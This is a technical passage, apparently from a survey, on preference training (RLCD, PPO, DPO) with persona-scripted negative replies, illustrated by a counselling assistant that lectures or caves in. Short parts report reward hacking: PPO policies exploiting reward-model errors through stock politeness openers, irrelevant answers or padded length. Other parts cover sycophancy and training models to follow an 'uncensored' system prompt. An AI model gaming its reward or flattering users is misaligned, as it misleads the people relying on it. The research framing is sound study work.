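In RLCD, the preference model and the policy learn from different texts. The preference model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to reply $y$ after prompt $x$, and it trains on the scripted pairs by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

PPO then trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

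where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from the reference model's. The first formula is the DPO loss with scores in place of log ratios, and it contains the scripted replies $y_w$ and $y_l$. The second contains only $y$, a reply that the policy has just written. Scripted replies therefore affect the policy only through the scores. With DPO, each update acts on the probability of the scripted reply itself.

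Suppose the scripted lectures tell clients "you need to stop drinking", while the policy actually lectures through leading questions such as "Don't you think six beers could be hurting your health?" Under RLCD, PPO makes the leading question less likely provided the preference model classifies it as a lecture. DPO makes "you need to stop drinking" less likely, and the leading question becomes rarer only if this change carries over to it.

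PPO also corrects faults in the proportion that the model produces them, whereas in DPO the dataset sets the proportion in advance. At the start of PPO, Qwen2.5-7B would write about twenty lectures for every capitulation, so most of the corrections would be to lectures, even if half the scripted negatives were capitulations.

Despite RLCD's success, scripted negatives may still fail to change a policy's own replies under DPO. Yang and colleagues didn't test DPO but list it as worth trying. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says DPO has the advantage that its loss doesn't depend on where the replies come from, so developers can use another model's text. It also notes that lowering DPO's loss isn't theoretically guaranteed to raise expected reward.

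The effect of the choice of route is hard to measure by comparing results from different papers, because the papers often differ in both data and algorithm. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier comparisons between on-policy and off-policy data.

A developer can also add a scorer to DPO. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, had the model Mixtral answer harmful requests, criticize its own answers and rewrite them. The rewrite was the chosen reply and the original was the rejected one. But about 18% of the rewrites failed a safety check by GPT-3.5, so many of the labels were unreliable. Gallego's loss for each pair uses the scorer's estimate $\tau$ of the probability that the rewrite really is better:

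$$-\big[\tau \log \sigma(m) + (1-\tau)\log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin. The loss is ordinary DPO when $\tau$ is 1 and reverses the pair when $\tau$ is 0. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the share of safe replies from 94% to 98% for one policy and from 86% to 96% for another. The loss corrects bad labels, but the policy still trains on the same borrowed texts, so the loss wouldn't help with a scripted lecture that has the right label but the wrong wording.

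Using a reward model has its own weakness, because PPO exploits the reward model's errors. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found that descriptions mentioning politeness led the policy to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which easily raised its score, so they removed many of those mentions. When they made the descriptions purely about harmlessness, the policy often avoided harm by writing something irrelevant.

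Length may be another such shortcut. After training on 7B data for helpfulness, the RLCD policy wrote replies averaging 118 tokens, while the RLAIF policy's averaged 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer replies satisfy the criterion better. This is plausible, but some of RLCD's lead may come from raters preferring longer replies.

### A test against the policy's own best and worst replies

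A reward model trained on scripted pairs has to score unscripted replies, and *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that this mismatch is a serious problem for RLCD. Its alternative gets both replies in a pair from the policy under the ordinary prompt. The researchers first train a preference model on some human-labelled pairs. The policy then writes 64 replies to each new prompt, and the preference model compares them in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. A new reward model trains on an equal mixture of these best-and-worst pairs and the human-labelled ones.

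The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model as both the policy and the reward model. The baseline reward model was trained on half the available human preferences, and the others were trained on the same half plus one extra source of pairs. The win rates below show how often a judge preferred the policy after reinforcement learning to the same policy before it. One judge was a model trained on separate human preferences, and the other was GPT-4.

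| Added to half the human data | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences | Win rate, trained judge | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| RLCD pairs | 68.8% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| RLAIF pairs | 71.1% | 81.2% | 68.8% |
| The other half of the human data | 71.6% | 83.2% | 70.6% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 85.1% | 70.9% |

Adding RLCD's pairs made the reward model less accurate. The policy also did worse according to the trained judge, although there was almost no difference when GPT-4 was the judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Pace and colleagues used the pairs that Yang and colleagues had released, which raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 65.6%. The best-and-worst pairs raised it to 66.7%.

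This result challenges RLCD, but the comparison changes several things at once. The T5 policy couldn't follow contrasting instructions, so in the summarization task a different model, PaLM 2 Bison, wrote both summaries in each RLCD pair. Its prompts contrasted single adjectives, such as "coherent" and "incoherent", and were cruder than a persona prompt with a motive and a list of behaviours. RLCD's pairs may have hurt performance because they came from another model, because they contained unrealistic faults or because some labels were wrong. West-of-N also needs human preferences to train its first preference model, whereas Yang and colleagues designed RLCD to work without any.

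Another test by Pace and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They sampled only two replies from the policy and let the preference model label them. Accuracy fell to 70.2%, below the baseline, even though both replies were on-policy. On-policy pairs therefore also need accurate labels, and picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 replies makes a labelling mistake less likely. Yang and colleagues give the same reason for using contrasting prompts.

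The second result supports the argument about distribution. When Pace and colleagues dropped the pairs that the policy was least likely to write, the reward model became better at picking good replies from among the policy's own. This helped even though the best-and-worst pairs were already orders of magnitude more probable under the policy than the replies in the human dataset. For a developer using persona prompts, this suggests that a separate scorer reduces the damage from unrealistic negatives but doesn't remove it.

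### Keeping the persona in the prompt

Both RLCD and the counselling study use the persona prompt to write a reply, then train the policy to do better under ordinary prompts. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) instead keeps the contrasting prompts in the training data and uses each pair twice. The safe reply is labelled as chosen and the unsafe one as rejected when the system prompt asks for a harmless assistant, and the labels are reversed when it describes an "uncensored" one.

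This teaches the policy to follow the system prompt, and neither reply is bad in itself. A policy that ignored the system prompt would have a reward margin of $m$ on one copy of the pair and $-m$ on the other. Its average loss would be lowest at $m = 0$, where it started, so it can't lower its loss by suppressing a phrase under both prompts. It can still use a superficial cue, such as avoiding "You know" under one prompt and favouring it under the other.

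Gallego compared this method with ordinary DPO, which used the same pairs but only the harmless system prompt. GPT-4 then checked whether each policy's replies to harmful requests matched whichever system prompt was in use. For OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training | Follows the harmless prompt | Follows the "uncensored" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 85% |
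| Ordinary DPO | 96% | 12% |
| Both prompts, with reversed pairs | 100% | 100% |

The DPO result is also relevant to scripted negatives because it shows that the effects of DPO can spread well beyond the training prompt. The policy trained only under the harmless prompt, but it also became much more cautious under a prompt that asked for the opposite. With a second model, SOLAR-Instruct, compliance with the "uncensored" prompt fell from 65% to zero. The experiment measured these effects in replies the policies wrote themselves. However, OpenHermes already gave unsafe replies to about a quarter of the requests under the harmless prompt, so the rejected replies showed a fault it often committed, which isn't true of every scripted fault.

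*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) extends the method from two opposite settings to several levels. A stronger model receives a scoring rubric for a writing style and a target score, and writes a reply that should earn that score. It also condenses the rubric and target into a system prompt of two or three sentences. Two replies with different targets again make two training examples, with the labels reversed. One rubric rewards fragmented, illogical film reviews, so a clear, conventional review is the right answer when the target score is low and the wrong one when it is high.

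This training used only 900 examples and improved all five models that Gallego tested. Mistral-Nemo-12B's replies fell within the requested range of scores 83% of the time, up from 60%, and Phi-4-14B went from 68% to 77%. DPO changed what these models wrote even though the training replies came from other models. But the test used the same system prompts as the training data. The models could also roughly order their replies by the requested level before training, so the training mostly improved an ability they already partly had.

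Reversed pairs would be wrong for a counselling service because they would teach the assistant to lecture whenever its system prompt described a lecturing counsellor. They could be useful for simulations in which students practise spotting bad counselling, or for making a generator that follows flawed persona prompts more reliably. To reduce lecturing under the ordinary prompt, the developer still needs pairs that reject lecturing replies under that prompt.

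## How scripted failures differ from a model's own, and how the difference is measured

A developer can pair a scripted lecture with the ordinary counsellor prompt, but the lecture may not be one the policy would have given in response to that prompt. The distribution gap has three parts: how common each kind of failure is (*frequency*), which prompts cause it (*trigger*) and how it reads (*wording*). The wording can differ because a scripted counsellor exaggerates the fault or has the style of whichever model is playing him. A developer has to measure each part differently.

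These three parts make up the whole gap. Every failure has a kind $k$ (a lecture, say), a prompt $x$ and a text $y$. If $p$ is the distribution of the policy's own failures, then

$$p(k,x,y) = p(k)\;p(x\mid k)\;p(y\mid x,k)$$

The factors correspond to frequency, trigger and wording, in that order. The distribution of scripted failures, $q$, factors the same way, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$ is the sum of three terms, one for each factor. Nobody can calculate that sum exactly for real replies, but it shows what a fair comparison has to hold fixed. A fair comparison of wording, for example, compares scripted lectures with the policy's own lectures on the same prompts. Otherwise a difference in frequency or trigger will look like a difference in wording.

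### Counting the policy's own failures

The policy's failure profile shows how often it fails in each way. The developer samples several replies to each of a few hundred ordinary prompts, has a judge model sort them by kind of failure, and counts each kind. These counts have to come from the policy's own replies. Razeghi points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) that the fixed candidate replies in a preference dataset don't reveal, for instance, how often a model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering.

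Measuring rare failures requires a large sample and an accurate judge. If the policy capitulates in 3% of replies, a sample of 200 should contain about six capitulations, but chance alone could make it two or ten. Judging errors are a bigger problem. In a sample of 1,000 replies with 30 real capitulations, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of the other 970 will add about 49 false ones, so most of the replies it flags will be false positives.

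To measure what triggers a failure, the developer calculates the failure rate separately for each type of prompt. Suppose a quarter of clients mention their health, and the policy lectures in 80% of its replies to them but only 10% of its replies to everyone else. About 73% of its lectures then follow a mention of health, compared with 25% for a script that lectures every client. Three quarters of the scripted lectures would therefore be replies to prompts that the policy usually handles well. The policy's overall lecturing rate of 27.5% wouldn't reveal this mismatch.

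A model scripted to be sycophantic can give in almost regardless of what the other person does. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, in 948 situations where someone pressed it to agree with them. The model answered under a neutral prompt and under three sycophantic personas: one agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. GPT-4o-mini then scored each reply for sycophancy. The personas averaged between 0.87 and 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the neutral prompt. Their averages stayed between 0.79 and 0.99 for every type of pressure.

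The neutral score is harder to interpret because an average of 0.35 could mean mild agreement in every situation or complete agreement in about a third of them. A developer would want different negative examples in each case, which is another reason to break the rate down by prompt.

The three personas were also less varied than their descriptions. GPT-4o-mini tried to identify which of five prompts had produced each reply (the fifth asked for the opposite of sycophancy). It identified the conflict-avoiding persona only 19% of the time, about chance, and mistook it for the warm one in 51% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it 39% of the time but was worse at identifying the warm persona. A motive may help a generator choose a suitable behaviour, but personas with different motives may still produce much the same failure.

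### Measuring the wording

The most direct check on wording is how likely the policy would be to write the scripted reply itself. The usual measure is the average log-probability per token:

$$s(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The prompt $x$ has to be the ordinary one, without the persona, because DPO will use the pair under that prompt. Dividing by length makes short and long replies comparable, but it also makes very large differences in probability look small. If scripted lectures average −2 and the policy's own lectures average −1, a typical 20-token scripted lecture is $e^{20}$ (nearly 500 million) times less likely than a typical one of the policy's own of the same length.

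The aim is for scripted lectures to score about the same as the policy's own lectures, since a higher score isn't always better. Bland or repetitive text scores well, and a generator set to favour the most likely words can write replies that score higher than the policy's own samples.

The measure can also miss obvious problems. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same calculation to deliberately distorted replies. Its method builds on *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, a model answers 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The vector is the model's average internal activations under the encouraging prompts minus the average under the suppressing ones. Adding it to the activations while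 the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

The replies became incoherent sooner when Izawa and colleagues strengthened a trait than when they weakened it. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the replies' average log-probability under the undistorted model fell by a similar amount in both cases, so a developer couldn't have identified the incoherent replies from that number alone.

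A second measure is how accurately a classifier can separate scripted lectures from the policy's own. The developer collects equal numbers of each on the same prompts, trains a small text classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart.

This accuracy gives a lower bound on the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of replies. The distance runs from 0 to 1. If it is $D$, the best possible classifier is right $(1+D)/2$ of the time, so 95% accuracy shows that $D$ is at least 0.9. Razeghi uses the same distance to bound how far an audit of fixed replies can differ from a model's behaviour in use. In the standard form of this result, the failure rates on the two distributions differ by at most $D$, which guarantees almost nothing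 when $D$ is 0.9.

Scripted pairs may still be useful when the distance is large. If every scripted lecture ended in an exclamation mark and the policy never used one, the distance would be 1, but deleting the exclamation marks might remove the difference. The developer therefore has to check which features the classifier relies on. In the sycophancy experiment, an obvious candidate was the lack of substance in the personas' replies. GPT-4o-mini scored them between 0.12 and 0.16 for depth of elaboration, compared with 0.70 for the neutral replies. Sycophancy itself may explain some of that difference, since agreeing takes less explanation than disagreeing, but a policy could also learn from such pairs that longer explanations are better.

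The answer can also depend on whether a researcher compares texts or activations. Jain and colleagues tested which of the three personas came closest to Gemma's neutral behaviour. The approval-seeker was most often closest when they compared the text of the replies (54% of cases), but the conflict-avoider was when they compared internal activations (85%). The text comparison is more relevant for choosing negatives because DPO trains on text, although the neutral replies include sound ones as well as failures.

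### How well models play flawed characters

Some of the difference in wording comes from bad acting. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a character and a scene from a work of fiction and told them to play the part as "an expert actor". The test had 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model listed every departure from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. Each performance started with 5 points. It lost half a point for every point of severity, plus a tenth of the worst single rating, and gained 0.15 points for each turn of dialogue.

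Moral heroes scored 3.21 on average, well-meaning characters with flaws 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Among villains, the traits with the largest deductions included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to get into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, but Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the subtle manipulation with a shouting match in which she called him an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. A ban on cartoonish hostility in a counselling script is meant to prevent the same substitution.

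Small changes to the prompt didn't help. Villains scored 2.61 when the model was told that it was the character and 2.60 when it was told to play the role. Letting models reason before answering lowered the villains' average from 2.59 to 2.57.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages the deceit and manipulation that villains need. This is plausible, and the Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked low at playing villains. But the experiment didn't compare one model before and after safety training, and the results for individual traits only partly fit the explanation. Among villains, the average deduction was larger for loyalty (3.74) than for manipulation (3.39) or cruelty (3.33). Villains may simply be harder to write, or the judge may be stricter with them.

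Most flawed assistants aren't villains. A counsellor who lectures out of concern for a client's health is a well-meaning character with a flaw, and the models played that type almost as well as they played heroes. Their performance dropped sharply when they played characters who put their own interests first. On this evidence, a developer should worry more about a script for an adviser who manipulates clients to earn a commission than about one for an adviser who nags. The models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at role-play.

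### When the source gives away the label

The two replies in a preference pair can also be mismatched with each other, if one source writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in safety training by varying which model wrote each reply. It did not vary the persona the model played, so its results apply to scripted negatives only by analogy.

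The researchers fine-tuned six policies, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety conversations. For each policy, they then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained a copy of the policy on each dataset with DPO. They gave every trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The *attack success rate* is the percentage of replies rated 5. A reward model picked the best and worst replies mentioned in the table.

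| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred reply from a public dataset | Policy's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| A larger model's | Policy's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best from the six policies | Worst from the six policies | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
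| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Human-preferred reply from a public dataset | The other reply in that dataset | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Policy's best | Policy's worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Every policy was safest after training on its own best and worst replies. The least safe policies were all trained on datasets in which an outside source always wrote the chosen reply and the policy always wrote the rejected one. When Wang and colleagues built datasets in the same ways from general prompts, the choice of source made almost no difference on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the safety problem.

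The proposed explanation is that the policy learned to recognise the source of each reply. When GPT-4o's replies were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier, which just adds up weighted features of a reply, could also separate the chosen replies from the rejected ones almost perfectly. When the pairs were the policy's own best and worst replies, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate may have had labels too weak or inconsistent for the policy to learn much from them.

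GPT-4o's phrasing habits could be the same kind of shortcut as the scripted counsellors' "You know". If those habits alone bring the reward margin to 5, the loss on a pair is already below 0.01, so learning what makes the reply safe can barely reduce it further.

But Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the cue. Starting with a dataset that gave an attack success rate of 51%, they tried to remove the most likely cues one at a time. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected replies, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs in which both replies were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests per test, each of these changes could be due to chance. The classifier shows that some cue was available, but not which one the policy used or whether it caused the unsafe behaviour.

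Wrong labels are another possible explanation. These policies already had some safety training, so some of their replies to harmful requests were probably refusals. Three of the datasets always label the policy's reply as rejected, even when it is harmless, so training on them may have taught the policies to refuse less.

Two datasets in the table share the same chosen replies, which are the human-preferred ones, and differ only in the rejected replies. Using the policy's own replies as the rejected ones, instead of the dataset's other replies, raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 points for all six policies. If on-policy negatives were simply better, the rate would have fallen. Taking negatives from the policy is therefore not enough by itself. The comparison can't show whether the harm came from mixing sources within a pair or from the unchecked labels, because the policy's replies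 introduced both.

Scripted negatives avoid part of this problem when one generator writes both replies, although the two prompts can still introduce cues of their own.

The ranking of the datasets also depends on how replies are judged. A cruder version of the attack success rate counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, pairs from the pool of 11 models did best, or tied for best, with every policy. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable because a harmless reply needn't contain a refusal phrase, but the advantage of the policy's own pairs is less certain than the table suggests.

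### Testing a detector on failures nobody scripted

It is hard to test directly whether a lesson learned from scripted failures extends to unscripted ones, but researchers have asked a similar question, whether a detector trained on artificial failures can recognise real ones.

Research on automatic news summaries, which often contained claims that weren't in the article, measured this difference early on. Researchers had been training detectors for such errors on accurate summaries they had corrupted by rule, for example by changing "Norfolk" to "Ohio". Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that these detectors scored over 90% on new corrupted summaries. On summaries that models had written from CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best detector scored 77%. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the detectors scored between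 51% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%.

The artificial errors were the wrong kind. The corruption rules mostly swapped names, numbers and pronouns, whereas 60% of the errors in the BBC summaries were additions of information that wasn't in the article. A second method used low-ranked paraphrases from a language model. These read more like genuine model errors, but detectors trained on them did no better on the BBC summaries. Training on only 2,000 BBC summaries in which people had marked the errors raised the best score to 79%.

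Yet detectors trained on those real errors scored at most 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Real examples helped partly because they came from the same kind of summary as the test. The models and corruption rules are old, but with persona scripts too, a detector can do very well on the failures its developer invented and still be useless on the ones a model produces.

Newer work uses *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had the small model Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Every character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for deception, and found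 one for sycophancy the same way, using five sycophantic and five blunt characters.

Mahadik and Skapars then used these directions, without further training, to detect deception and sycophancy in ten other datasets, and report that the directions transferred "non-trivially". Probes that used only the main few persona directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes that used all the activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. This suggests that the model represents scripted failures and those in other datasets in partly similar ways.

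The result is limited because some of the ten datasets consist of role-play or instructed deception rather than unprompted failures. The sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. A flattering persona could therefore produce good examples of one form of sycophancy but none of the other.

Jain and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios without a persona, in which the situation creates the pressure to be sycophantic: someone vulnerable wants reassurance, a promotion is at stake, or a hostile person threatens to retaliate. They trained a probe on activations from the three sycophantic personas and tested whether it could match each scenario to the right type of sycophancy. Its accuracy ranged from 33% to 45% depending on the network layer, compared with 33% for guessing.

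The persona prompts had shifted all the activations in a way unrelated to the type of sycophancy. After the researchers corrected for this shift, accuracy rose to 82% at the best layer and to between 45% and 65% at the others. Probes trained directly on the new scenarios reached at least 97%. The personas seem to have produced part of the internal pattern that situational pressure produces, along with other changes from the persona prompts.

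In the steering experiments, Izawa and colleagues found that the same three attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens, contributed strongly to all six traits they tested in Qwen2.5-7B, from malice to humour. These heads mainly affected style. A persona prompt may therefore cause some changes that have little to do with the fault it describes, and both a classifier and a policy in training could learn those changes.

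The sycophancy test is less direct than it looks, however, because its labels record which kind of pressure a scenario applies, not whether Gemma gave in. The probe also distinguishes between types of sycophancy, whereas a developer mainly needs to tell a sycophantic reply from a sound one. When the researchers added 20 neutral scenarios as a fourth category, the best accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

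Artificial training data sometimes transfers well to real data. A workshop talk is listed on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Its abstract describes probes trained on synthetic data to detect conversations in which serious harm is possible. Their mean AUROC on varied real-world data was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. But these probes detect what a conversation is about, not a fault in the model's replies. It is probably easier to invent a realistic medical emergency than to imitate the way a particular model lectures.

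A developer can run a version of this test before starting DPO. They train a small text classifier to tell scripted lectures from good replies, then check whether it can also separate the policy's own lectures from its own good replies, which they already have from measuring the failure profile. If the classifier scores 95% on new scripted lectures and 55% on the policy's, the scripted pairs probably teach the wrong distinction. A high score on both would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a policy can learn to recognise a lecture and still write one.

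## What a DPO update does with a reply the model never gives

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts in each pair. If the policy would never have written the rejected text, making that text even less likely lowers the loss but may not change anything a client reads. The gradient of the loss shows how this happens and when a scripted negative can have more effect.

### The three parts of the gradient

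Let $m$ be the reward margin of one pair, so that the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin is $\beta$ times a difference between two log ratios, and because the reference model is frozen, only the policy's log-probabilities change during training. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

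where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. The $y_w$ term therefore pushes the chosen reply up, the $y_l$ term pushes the rejected reply down, and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is a weight on both pushes.

The weight shrinks as the margin grows. At the start $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. When $m$ reaches 2.3, $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.09, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little further effect.

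The weight doesn't depend on how likely the rejected reply was to begin with, so it starts at $\beta/2$ for both a real lecture and a scripted one that the policy would almost never give. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that the weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the downward push on an "easy negative", even when the loss on the pair is small.

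### Four replies to one client

Suppose a counsellor model has only four possible replies to the client with his five or six beers. It gives a good reply with probability 0.60, lectures him with probability 0.35, gives in to him with probability 0.049, and produces a scripted faulty reply with probability 0.001. Each reply has an independent score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials.

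A DPO update can lower the loss by reducing only the rejected reply's probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss approaches zero as this probability does, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen reply.

If the scripted reply is the negative, and training cuts its odds against the good reply a hundredfold, this frees less than 0.001 of probability. The good reply stays at about 0.60. If the real lecture is the negative and its odds fall by the same factor, the good reply rises to about 0.92. In general, cutting the odds of a reply with probability $p$ by a factor of $k$ changes the good reply's probability from $g$ to

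$$\frac{g}{1 - p\,(1 - 1/k)}$$

so the possible gain depends on how often the policy gave the rejected reply in the first place.

The training metrics don't show the difference. With $\beta$ at 0.5, both cases have a reward margin of 0.5 × log 100 (about 2.3), a loss of about 0.10 on the pair, and a reward accuracy of 100%.

A full DPO update also pushes the good reply up. With independent scores, it raises the good reply's score and lowers the rejected one's by equal amounts, so a tenfold change in each gives the same margin of 2.3. The results are:

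| What training does | Good | Lecturing | Caving in | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Pushes the scripted reply down | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.049 | 0.00001 |
| Pushes the lecture down | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
| Pushes the scripted reply down and the good one up | 0.94 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.00002 |
| Pushes the lecture down and the good reply up | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |

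The upward push on the good reply produced all of the 0.94, even though the scripted negative appears to have helped. Raising the good reply's score by the same amount without any negative would also give 0.94. The developer couldn't tell this from the training curves, because the two full DPO runs would have the same loss and margin at every step.

The table also shows a side effect of using real lectures. When training only makes the lecture less likely, caving in becomes about 50% more common, because the lost probability goes to the other replies in proportion to how likely each already was.

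Cho and colleagues propose a change to the loss, called Bounded DPO, that limits how much it can fall through the rejected reply alone. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with the mixture

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's probability. Once the rejected reply is rare, the loss can fall much further only if the chosen reply becomes more likely. For a dataset with a single pair, they prove that the chosen reply keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, provided every step lowers the loss.

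In the four-reply example with $\lambda$ at 0.5, Bounded DPO's version of the margin would be 0.34 after pushing down only the scripted reply and 0.55 after pushing down only the lecture, so a developer could tell the two runs apart. But Bounded DPO only makes the loss depend more on the good reply, and the scripted reply is no better as a negative than before.

Cho and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected reply's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the reply becomes rarer. This is less of a problem than the factor suggests for a network that adjusts scores, because changing a rare reply's score barely changes its probability. This small effect cancels the large factor, so the push on the score is of ordinary size.

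### Replies that share parameters

The four-reply example is too simple because a language model doesn't store a separate score for each reply. The same parameters produce all of them, so pushing on one text moves others. For a small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in any other reply $y'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g(y')\cdot g(y_w) - g(y')\cdot g(y_l)\big]$$

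where $g(y)$ is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If $y'$ is one of the policy's own lectures, it becomes rarer when its gradient overlaps more with the scripted lecture's than with the good reply's. A scripted negative can therefore work even if the policy would never write it. It can also do harm, if its gradient overlaps strongly with those of good replies.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured how these pushes spread. They ran DPO on several models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, and repeated this with a second dataset. During training they tracked the probabilities of texts that weren't in the pairs, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected replies. The rephrased rejected replies lost probability faster than the rephrased chosen ones.

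So lowering the probability of a rejected reply also lowers the probability of its rephrasings. This is encouraging for scripted negatives, but a rephrasing keeps the content of the original. A lecture the policy writes itself may make a different point in a different tone from the scripted one, and the gradients of the two could overlap much less.

Ren and Sutherland also measured how fine-tuning on one text affected others, and found that the models treated all of ChatGPT's replies as very similar, regardless of meaning. They suggest that a generator's recurring phrases make its texts recognisable. When one generator writes both replies in a pair, the effect of these phrases appears in both terms of the formula and should mostly cancel.

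### The squeezing effect

Probabilities add up to 1, so if training makes one reply less likely, something else must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland describe a *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down a rejected reply moves probability towards whatever was already most likely.

The softmax explains why. Suppose training takes a step of size $\varepsilon$ that only pushes down $y_l$. The scores change by

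$$\Delta s_l = -\,\varepsilon\,(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta s_i = +\,\varepsilon\,\pi_i \;\text{ for every other reply } i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ before the step. The likeliest reply gets the largest increase in score. If the rejected reply was common, it has plenty of probability to give up. If it was already rare, nearly all of the likeliest reply's gain has to come from the remaining replies. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect the effect to be worst for unlikely negatives.

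In the four-reply example, a step with $\varepsilon = 1$ against the scripted reply raises the probability of the good reply from 0.60 to 0.67 and lowers that of the lecture from 0.35 to 0.30. This helps only because the good reply was already the most likely. If a model lectures with probability 0.60 and gives the good reply with probability 0.35, the same step would raise the probability of lecturing to 0.67. In the counselling study, Qwen2.5-7B confronted resisting clients in 60% of its replies, so it is closer to the second model.

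A full DPO update on four independent scores would avoid the problem, because pushing the chosen reply up and pushing the rejected reply down have exactly opposite effects on the other scores. In real text, these effects cancel only at the first token where the replies differ. After that, the two pushes act on predictions that follow different words, so their effects needn't cancel.

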